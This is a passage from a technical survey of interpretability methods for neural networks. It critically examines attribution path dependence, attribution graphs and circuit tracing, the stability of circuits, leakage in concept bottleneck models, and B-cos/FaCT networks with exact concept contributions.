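If an output comes from a non-linear combination of units, there may be no correct way to divide it among them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises this possibility and connects it with path dependence, meaning that each unit's share depends on the route from the baseline to the actual activations.

In the AND network, if *a* rises to 1 before *b* does, the output doesn't change until *b* rises, so *b* gets all the credit. If *b* rises first, *a* gets all the credit. In the OR network, whichever unit rises first gets all of it. The sum is the only one of the three networks where each unit gets 0.5 along every path. For AND and OR, the straight path's even split is a compromise between two contradictory attributions, which differ by the size of the second difference.

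Olah and colleagues replied that attribution between adjacent layers is safe because the mapping from one layer to the next is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they said, without giving measurements, that in their experience attribution between high-level features and the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input, and they believed that path dependence was "not a dominating concern".

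The claim about adjacent layers holds for the weighted sum a unit receives, but not for the activation it passes on. The AND network is a single ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, so one layer is enough to make the credit depend entirely on the path. A last layer like GoogLeNet's is an exception because its logit is a weighted sum with no ReLU after it, so every path gives the same shares of credit.

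For layers further apart, most of the evidence is indirect. In GoogLeNet, gradient times activation correlates highly with the effect of removing single filters, but this correlation cannot detect interactions. If the output is the product *ab* and both units are 1, gradient times activation perfectly predicts the effect of removing either unit, even though neither affects the output when the other is 0. Removing groups of units is a better test. In the small digit classifier of Shrikumar and colleagues, averaging gradients along a path predicted the effects of such removals no better than the final gradient did, so the path seems to have mattered little there.

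Chen and colleagues found that sums contribute most to the output, which also supports Olah and colleagues, as does the success of additive scores in locating the heads for arithmetic. The evidence against them is that Butler and colleagues could remove additional heads by taking interactions into account, and that Shapley values outperformed single removals in Inception-v3. On balance, the reply is plausible if the goal is to find the most important units near the output. It is much weaker as a defence of the exact shares, or of attribution from the middle of a network, where many of the recognisable detectors are.

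The reply does not address encoded absences. If the spaniel detector is at zero both in the baseline and on the setter photograph, it can stay at zero along the whole path between them, and any such path gives it a share of zero. Different paths can therefore all give the same shares while the explanation leaves out the detector that determined the choice between the breeds.

Olah and colleagues suggested that an explanation could show how much its scores depend on the path. A rough version would take two runs per unit, one with the unit removed from the full network and one with it added alone to the baseline. If the loss from removing the unit differs from the gain from adding it, the unit's share depends on the path. A match is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel, and a network with only one working unit is in a state far from any it reached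 in training.

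## Tracing a decision from layer to layer

The scores discussed so far measure how much a hidden unit contributes to the logit. The same calculation can measure how much it contributes to a unit in a later layer, with that unit's activation replacing the logit as the output to explain. Repeating this from layer to layer produces an attribution graph, a diagram of units joined by edges with contribution scores for one decision. If a list of contributors includes both a "floppy ear" channel and a "dog's head" channel, the graph can also show that the ear channel contributed mostly by activating the head channel.

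### Scoring an edge

The weight of an edge depends on how much the lower unit adds to the upper one and on how much the upper one matters. LRP already computes this weight when it passes relevance down. If a "dog's head" unit has a relevance of 2 for the Labrador logit and an ear detector supplies three quarters of its input, the edge between them gets 1.5. To connect whole channels, Achtibat and colleagues add up these shares over all positions:

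*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = Σᵤ Σᵥ *R*ᵤᵢ←ᵥⱼ

Here *u* runs over the positions of the lower channel *i*, and *v* over those of the upper channel *j*.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a gradient version of the same idea:

edge weight = (*h*ᵢ · ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*h*ᵢ) / *h*ⱼ · *s*ⱼ

The part in brackets is gradient times activation with unit *j* as the output. Dividing it by *h*ⱼ gives a fraction of *j*'s activation, and multiplying that fraction by *s*ⱼ, the score of unit *j* for the logit, gives a share of the logit. If the two units are several layers apart, the gradient can include or exclude the routes through units in between. Arora and colleagues found better subnetworks in their tests when they excluded these routes, so that edges measured only direct effects.

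To build a graph, a researcher picks a target, scores every unit in the layer below, keeps the few with the largest edges, and makes each of those a new target. Keeping only a few is unavoidable because two adjacent 512-channel layers have 262,144 possible edges between them.

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this search, which traces single paths through a language model. It defines the influence of a path as the product of the derivatives along it. By the chain rule, the influences of all the paths between two points add up to the total derivative. The search starts with only an input word and the output, finds the node in the first layer that carries the most influence between them, fixes it, and moves up a layer. This is fast, but it can miss the strongest path, and a node looks unimportant if its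 positive and negative paths cancel. About three quarters of the nodes on the paths found were skip connections, which copy a word's activations past the attention heads unchanged.

### What pruning discards

Suppose the edges kept at each step carry 80% of the relevance. After three steps, the graph accounts for 0.8³, or 51%, of the target's score. The missing half may consist of hundreds of weak edges that together outweigh any single edge in the graph. It may also include all the evidence against the class, if the rule keeps only positive edges. Errors also multiply across steps. If a method gives a unit twice its correct share, everything traced through that unit is doubled too, and the search may follow the wrong branch.

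The pruning rule affects what remains of a graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds graphs for language models' mistakes, either keeps edges above a fixed cut-off or keeps a fixed share of the relevance between each pair of layers. Pruning can leave fragments with no connection to the answer, so the method then keeps only nodes and edges on a route to the final prediction. A fixed share produces graphs of different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) keeps enough nodes to account for 80% of the influence in a diffusion model, a network that generates images from text. The median graph kept 310 nodes when the target was a feature in the image-processing stream and 493 when it was in the text stream, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence was more evenly spread in the text stream, so reaching 80% took more nodes.

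### A bee eater on a branch

Achtibat and colleagues built a graph of this kind for a photograph that VGG-16 classified as "bee eater", a brightly coloured bird. The target is channel 102 in the last convolutional layer, which they named "animal on branch" after looking at its examples. They followed the two largest contributions at each step through the two layers below. Some of the channels there respond to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby"), and others to the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). The graph labels each edge with its percentage of the relevance flow, and a heatmap for each channel shows where in the photograph the channel detected its pattern.

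This explains more than the channel's name, "animal on branch," which could describe a channel that detects any kind of animal. For this photograph, the channel relied on feathers and wood. Achtibat and colleagues note that other paths can activate the same channel, so a squirrel on a branch might produce a different graph.

They conclude that feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures activate the channel, but the edges alone do not show that the combination is required. If channel 102 combined wood and feathers the way the earlier AND and sum networks combined ears and snout, LRP without the constant would give each edge half of the relevance in both cases. Two thick edges into a node therefore show that both lower units contributed to this activation, but not whether the upper unit needed both. Testing that would require removing the wood channel, the feather channel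 and then both, or computing an interaction score for the pair.

### The Visual Concept Connectome

The bee-eater graph describes one photograph and treats each channel as one concept. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, instead describe a whole class and look for concepts spread over many channels. They start with 50 photographs of the class. Working down from the top layer, they divide each photograph into regions with similar activations, using the regions from each layer to limit the divisions in the layer below. They then run each region through the network with the rest of the photograph blanked out, and cluster the resulting activations. Each cluster is a concept, and its centre is a node of the graph.

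For the edge from an early concept to a later one, they compute a direction in the early layer as TCAV does, with the early concept's regions and random images as the two sets. They take the regions that belong to the later concept and check, for each one, whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. The weight is

edge weight = (regions for which the step helps) / (all regions of the later concept).

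A weight of 0.9 means that the early concept helps in 90% of cases, however slightly. A concept that helps a little in every case therefore gets a higher weight than one that helps a lot in half of them. The weights of a node's incoming edges also don't add up to a fixed total. So unlike LRP's, these weights are not shares of a decision.

In the graph for "tow truck" in VGG-16, a concept Kowal and colleagues describe as "wheel on the road" draws on one concept for wheels and another for asphalt. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and one for surroundings such as roads, trees and the car in tow, and both strongly influence the class. In graphs covering every layer of three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way up and fell to about two at the top, usually the object and its background.

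Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by suppressing one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, across 50 classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Their test of the edges is weaker. They found that concepts with strong average connections to a class tended to have image regions that scored highly for that class when shown to the network alone. But a concept whose region shows most of a tow truck would probably score highly on both measures even if some of the edges in between were wrong.

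Kowal and colleagues also used the method to examine why ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tricycle "rickshaw". They built a graph for each class and checked which graph's concepts each region of the photograph was closer to. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, while the background and a collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four layers onwards. They suggest that the hood and background may have caused the error. The comparison measures resemblance, so confirming the cause would require a further test, such as suppressing the hood concept to see whether the label changes.

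### Graphs for language models

Most work on attribution graphs now concerns language models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and an MLP block, a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream.

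A circuit is a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), built circuits from sparse autoencoder features. They compared pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", scored each feature by its effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is", and kept the highest-scoring features. The circuits could also include error terms for whatever the autoencoders failed to reproduce, and these were scored too, although they can't be interpreted.

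Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained features that imitate the computation of the MLP blocks instead of reproducing a layer's activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. When the features replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model, the most likely next word or word fragment stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine what information moves where, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range. The output then matches the original exactly, and an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is simply

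*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the fixed weight of all the direct routes to *t*. The incoming edges add up to the total input of *t*.

To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues replace the edge weights with their absolute values and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If the table *A* holds these scaled weights, the influence of every node on every other is

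*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …,

where *A* covers routes of one step, *A*² routes of two steps, and so on. They then drop the nodes with little influence on the output. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score (share of important nodes' input explained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
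| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A feature responds to the sum of its inputs, so it cannot compute some things in one step. Suppose a feature should respond only when two digits add up to 5. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits occur in the same places. If the first two sums both exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, although neither equals 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features. In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one such feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. It adds the inputs from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and its threshold is high enough that both must be present. The graph's edges do not show this threshold.

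Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will continue with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but because the attention patterns are frozen, it cannot show why the model retrieved that word, which is the interesting part. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they too miss encoded absences.

### Circuits of plain neurons

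Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computation, and Arora and colleagues questioned whether circuits need one. They used the subject-verb test of Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of prompts for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. They measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained after they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, and then how much remained when they replaced the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

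Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits made from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, a method related to LRP that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests, and neuron circuits were as small as those made from autoencoder features. Keeping about a tenth of the possible edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons preserved over 80% of the preference.

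They also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high scores. They manually selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states.

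So learned features aren't necessary for finding a small set of units that controls a behaviour, and neurons avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But the result may still be hard for people to understand. A neuron can matter for a decision and still have several unrelated meanings, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, automates the descriptions. It also shows that RelP satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores across the residual stream at any layer add up to the logit. The case for learned features remains stronger in vision transformers, where people rated autoencoder features as more recognisable than neurons in every layer.

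### Consistency, specificity and small choices

A circuit that passes these tests may still be one of many that would have passed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined this with six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as the share of each example's units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. They repeated everything with RelP and with EAP-IG, a method based on Integrated Gradients:

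| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Extra damage to own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The large components recur because every task requires them, so a circuit made of them explains little about any particular task. The neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next. In the one model Li and Subramani checked, autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

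A model may well use different neurons for different sums, so the low consistency of neurons is not necessarily a fault when explaining a single decision. The methods' disagreement about the same example is more troubling. The rank correlation between EAP-IG and RelP scores for large components was only 0.36 on average. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. That is less than the overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

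*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses the same overlap measure, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit with each resample. The average overlap was 0.561; two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.799. They tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

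Changing the search settings reduced the overlap between circuits more. In a small Llama model, the overlap with a typical circuit fell as low as 0.071 on a task about who receives an object. But these circuits were tiny and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their differences are weak evidence. The task of choosing a year later than a given one provides stronger evidence. Six of the seven settings produced circuits with almost the same error, around 20%, yet their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

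Some of this variation is real rather than estimation error. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation across inputs was still about half the average effect. With a fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also points to both causes. CEAP, a better-founded estimate, gave circuits that were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, and usually more stable, with similar accuracy. However, differently worded prompt templates activated distinct circuits, so a single graph for all of them would combine several mechanisms.

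Standard graphs of autoencoder features are built on the assumption that a TopK autoencoder selects the same features after an intervention as before it. But Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing a single feature changed the selection in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In one pair of layers, the median error of the graph's feature predictions was 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Repeating the selection after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.121, but the corrected graph predicted the model's choice of verb less accurately. Features that enter or leave the selection change by large amounts, which add up to a bigger change than the one in the model itself.

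### Testing a graph by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became less reliable than the predicted directions.

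Tests on the sum 36 + 59 only partly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the route for the last digit from the route for the rough size of the sum, but it did not predict the exact answer in the second test. The tests were also lenient, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

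A single edge measures how much one unit added to another with everything else frozen. The claim that a decision depended on a chain of edges goes further, because it is about what would have happened if one link had been different. It also relies on the pruning, approximation and naming that produced the chain, so it is a hypothesis until someone tests it. For the bee eater, lowering the wood channel should lower the "animal on branch" channel and, through it, the logit. Repeating this while holding the "animal on branch" channel at its original value should shrink the effect on the logit by roughly this route's weight in the graph. If the logit falls just as far as before, the wood channel influenced the decision by some other route.

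## Networks built so that concept contributions add up

All the methods so far explain a network that is already trained, and for most layers their scores are estimates. The alternative is to design a network whose decision passes through units with known meanings, so that the logit is a sum of their contributions. The scores then don't need to be estimated, because the network computes them to reach its decision.

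### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, has two parts. A concept encoder turns the photograph into scores between 0 and 1 for a list of named concepts. A simple classifier, usually a linear one, then computes the label from those scores alone. The standard version needs training photographs that people have marked with the concepts present. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used six concepts, including "striped chest" and "white throat", to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows.

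This example uses invented numbers to show how three of those concepts might produce a label. The classifier adds a constant of −1 to their contributions, and a positive logit means "Savannah sparrow".

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
| White throat | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 |

The logit is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the label is "Le Conte's sparrow". A user who sees stripes on the bird's chest can correct the score for chest stripes to 1. This raises the concept's contribution from 0.4 to 4 and the logit to 3.2, which changes the label to "Savannah sparrow".

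The weights are fixed, as in GoogLeNet's last layer, so setting a concept's score to zero would lower the logit by that concept's contribution.

### Leakage

The sum is interpretable only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Suppose a vehicle classifier has a concept called "wheel", and the encoder gives it 0.99 for trucks and 0.90 for cars. Both scores indicate that a wheel is present. But if the classifier gives the concept a weight of 100 for "truck", the gap of 0.09 becomes a difference of 9 in the "truck" logit, and the explanation attributes that difference to wheels even though both vehicles have them. This problem is called leakage, because the scores carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, such a score is no longer the probability that the concept is present.

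Leakage depends partly on how the encoder and the classifier learn. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three training schemes. In joint training, the two learn together, so the encoder can adapt its scores to help the classifier. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the classifier then learns from its scores, so the classifier can still exploit accidental differences in them. Researchers had found leakage under both schemes by 2021. In independent training, the classifier learns from the human concept labels instead of the encoder's scores. These labels are all 0 or 1, so the classifier never learns to tell a score of 0.90 from 0.99.

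The clearest recent evidence comes from Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 labelled concepts, which many classes share. A classifier that receives the true concept labels gets only about 12% of the images right. Bottlenecks with graded scores did far better than that:

| Model | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part (objects) | CUB (birds) |
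|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks with graded scores | 71–75% | 80–83% | 70–74% |
| Bottlenecks with yes-or-no scores | 9–10% | 52–70% | 72–73% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77% | 89% | 73% |

On PartImageNet, most of the graded models' accuracy on the classes must come from something other than the labelled concepts. The usual checks would not have detected this, because the models identified the concepts with 98–99% accuracy.

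To quantify leakage, Alshami and colleagues use a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). For concept *i* it is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted score, *c*ᵢ the true label and *y* the class. *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the class. Yes-or-no bottlenecks scored almost zero and graded ones scored higher.

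Averaging leakage over concepts can understate it, since forty scores may each carry little information about the class and still identify it together. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains one simple classifier on the true labels of a set of concepts and another on the predicted scores, and compares their performance. A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.0017 for a fourth, ECBM. But ECBM's concepts leak little because it bypasses them and predicts the label from the image.

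*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly, in two ways. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training photographs and retrains the model. The concept labels then contain no information about the class, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the classifier was relying on something other than the concepts. A "label-free" bottleneck, which learns without human concept labels, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. The second test also shows that a user who corrects a concept in a leaking model may make its classification worse.

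The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. In the table, rounding loses almost no accuracy for birds, where the concepts are highly informative about the species, but nearly all of it on PartImageNet. Rounding may not remove leakage completely, because an encoder can still get a concept wrong in a way that helps predict the label. Adding enough concepts for the task would reduce the need for leakage, but somebody has to label them. Deleting a suspect concept is unreliable, since Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, warn that the remaining concepts may carry its signal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead represents the extra information as separate terms in the sum. Each logit is the total of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, so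 a reader can at least see how much the named concepts leave unexplained.

A concept score can also fail to reflect whether the concept is present in the image. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on synthetic pictures with one of the bird's attributes swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance. They may have learned which concepts go with each species and inferred the concepts from the species. In that case the explanation reverses the order, because the model assigned the sparrow a striped chest after recognising the species from its overall look.

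### B-cos layers

FaCT, short for "faithful concept traces", learns its concepts with a sparse autoencoder instead of using a fixed list. It places these concepts inside a network made of B-cos layers.

Unlike an ordinary unit, a B-cos unit, which *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced, has no constant. It computes

(*ŵ* · *x*) · |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(*B* − 1),

where *ŵ* is the list of weights scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how well the input matches the weights. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they have nothing in common. Take the input (3, 4), which has length 5, and let *B* be 2. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) matches it perfectly and outputs 5. For a unit with weights (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is only 1.8.

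For any one input, the cosine is just a number that rescales the weights. The unit therefore computes a weighted sum, and a stack of such layers also reduces to a single weighted sum:

*F*(*x*) = *W*(*x*) · *x*

The weights *W*(*x*) are different for every image, but for a given image the pixel contributions add up exactly to the logit. This requires removing the network's constants, because their contribution to the logit would not be assigned to any pixel. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some small networks with constants, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the top two classes.

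A ReLU network without constants also reduces to a weighted sum for each image, but B-cos units have the advantage of reaching their maximum only when their weights match the input, so training pushes the weights towards recognisable patterns. Böhle and colleagues tested this with nine photographs of different classes arranged in a grid. For a B-cos ResNet-50, 90% of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right photograph, compared with 27% for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. With standard training, B-cos convolutional networks were between 0.2 and 2 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones. The smallest vision transformer lost 10 points, but the larger ones lost less than one.

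### From concepts to a logit in FaCT

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, start with a trained B-cos network, keep its weights fixed and cut it at one layer. Call the activations at position *p* in that layer *h*ₚ. An autoencoder without constants turns them into concept strengths and then back into activations:

*u*ₚ = TopK(ReLU(*Eh*ₚ)), *ĥ*ₚ = Σₖ *u*ₚₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the direction of concept *k*. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and in most versions no more than 32 are active at any position.

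In FaCT, the upper layers receive the reconstruction *ĥ* instead of *h*, so the label depends only on the concepts. When researchers use an autoencoder to study an already trained network, the part of *h* that it fails to reconstruct still influences the decision and remains unexplained.

Since the upper layers are B-cos layers, the logit *L* of a class is a weighted sum of the reconstructed activations, with weights *W*ₚ that depend on the image. Replacing *ĥ*ₚ by its concepts and changing the order of the sums gives

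*L* = Σₚ *W*ₚ · *ĥ*ₚ = Σₚ *W*ₚ · (Σₖ *u*ₚₖ*d*ₖ) = Σₖ [Σₚ *u*ₚₖ (*W*ₚ · *d*ₖ)].

The expression in square brackets is the contribution of concept *k*. At each position, it multiplies the concept's strength by the weight the upper layers give to its direction.

Each concept's activation is likewise an exact sum of pixel contributions, because a ReLU only multiplies its input by 1 or 0 and the encoder and lower layers add no constants. If the network has autoencoders at two layers, a later concept's activation is a sum of contributions from earlier concepts. In one example, an early "curve" concept contributes 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept's activation, and an early "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

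### Accuracy and the quality of the concepts

In every test on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, inserting the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. This is in addition to any loss from the B-cos layers. The autoencoder added little computation. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 images with it and 104 seconds without it.

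Parchami-Araghi and colleagues devised the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. It uses DINOv2 features to describe the pixels that contribute to the concept in each image, measures how similar these descriptions are across images, and subtracts the similarity for random regions. In the last block of ResNet-50, the average score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels. In the third of DenseNet's four blocks, the averages were 0.39 and 0.11. Human part labels would not have covered many of these concepts, such as a ship's mast or the white blaze on a dog's face.

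The group also asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of concepts on a five-point scale. The sample contained 200 FaCT concepts from DenseNet-121 and 60 channels from the B-cos network, half of each from an early layer and half from a late one. Each question showed the ten images that activated the concept most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the channels in both layers. Every volunteer's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C²-score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

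Some volunteers also saw which pixels contributed to the concept, and this raised ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point. However, the published comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without this help, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating even if nothing changes. The ratings may also be a poor guide to whether people understood the concept, like the confidence ratings in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

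FaCT also inherits some of the instability of sparse autoencoders. On a scale where 1 means identical concepts, the dictionary's stability was 0.76 in an early layer of DenseNet and 0.70 in the last block when the researchers changed how many concepts could be active at once. But because the autoencoder is part of the classifier, the concept contributions in each version still add up to that version's output.

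### A basketball game classified as volleyball

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used FaCT to examine a photograph of basketball that DenseNet-121 labelled "volleyball". Heatmaps for the two logits did not explain the confusion. Among the concepts with the largest contributions, four supported both labels: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept supported only "volleyball", and another supported only "basketball".

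This comparison is possible because all classes share one set of concepts. CRAFT, an earlier method, finds separate concepts for each class. For the same photograph, it listed what looked like a floor concept for both classes but did not link the two.

The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not why "volleyball" scored higher. The gap between the logits is exactly the sum of the differences between each concept's two contributions. The published figure doesn't allow readers to calculate these differences, because it gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive evidence for its own class, and the two classes have different totals. The concept that supported only "volleyball" is not very informative either, because the automatic method the group used to name the concepts also called it "volleyball".

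### An exact sum and the effect of removal

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call FaCT's explanations faithful by design. They are faithful in the sense that the contributions add up to the logit, and the weights in the sum are the ones the network applied to this image. But removing one concept in FaCT changes the weights of the others, so a concept's contribution does not necessarily predict what happens when someone removes it, unlike in a concept bottleneck with a linear classifier.

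The two B-cos units from the earlier example are enough to show the difference. Let the inputs 3 and 4 be the strengths of two concepts, *a* and *b*:

| Unit and output | Concept | Contribution | Gradient times activation | Fall in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.6, 0.8), output 5 | *a* | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.44 |
| | *b* | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.92 |
| Weights (1, 0), output 1.8 | *a* | 1.8 | 2.95 | 1.8 |
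| | *b* | 0 | −1.15 | −1.2 |

In the unit with weights (1, 0), concept *b* contributes zero, but removing it raises the output from 1.8 to 3 because the input matches the weights better without it. A reader who looked only at the contributions would conclude that *b* did not matter, even though it reduced the unit's output by 40%.

Gradient times activation lets the cosine vary, so it gives *b* a negative score. Its score for *a* is less accurate, but its scores also add up to exactly 1.8. An exact sum is therefore not enough to choose between the two methods.

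Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that if the weights in a sum can depend on the input in any way at all, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty during training that keeps the weights nearly constant for similar inputs. FaCT has no such penalty. *SIC* (2025) also uses B-cos explanations, and its proof that they are faithful explicitly treats the weights as fixed for the image in question.

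Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) argue in *B-cos GNNs* that the sum is meaningful as well as exact, because B-cos weights align with the input and so show which patterns the network has learned to respond to. This is a good reason to prefer them to the weights of an ordinary ReLU network when the aim is to see what the network responded to, but it does not mean that the contributions predict the effect of removal.

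The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the problem at its final step. A known concept's contribution to a logit is its activation times the product of two fixed vectors, one for the concept and one for the output word. Setting the activation to zero with the other terms fixed therefore removes exactly that contribution from the logit.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran one test relevant to how much this problem matters in FaCT. For eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, they deleted concepts from the most to the least important and recorded the fall in the logit and in accuracy. Both fell faster, especially in early layers, when concepts were ranked by FaCT's contributions than when they were ranked by the plain gradient or by Sobol indices. The plain gradient ignores how strongly a concept is present, while Sobol indices estimate importance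 from random combinations of concepts. Computing the Sobol indices for so many concepts took more than 32,000 runs per image, even after the group cut the number of sampling designs to an eighth of what CRAFT uses.

These are weak competitors. Gradient times activation would have been stronger, and it is among the methods that Fel and colleagues proved optimal for a linear last layer. The test also checks only the order of the concepts, not whether a contribution of 2 means that the logit would fall by 2 if the concept were removed. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that deletion tests have serious unresolved limitations as measures of faithfulness. A better check would compare each contribution with the measured fall in the logit, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did for their own model.

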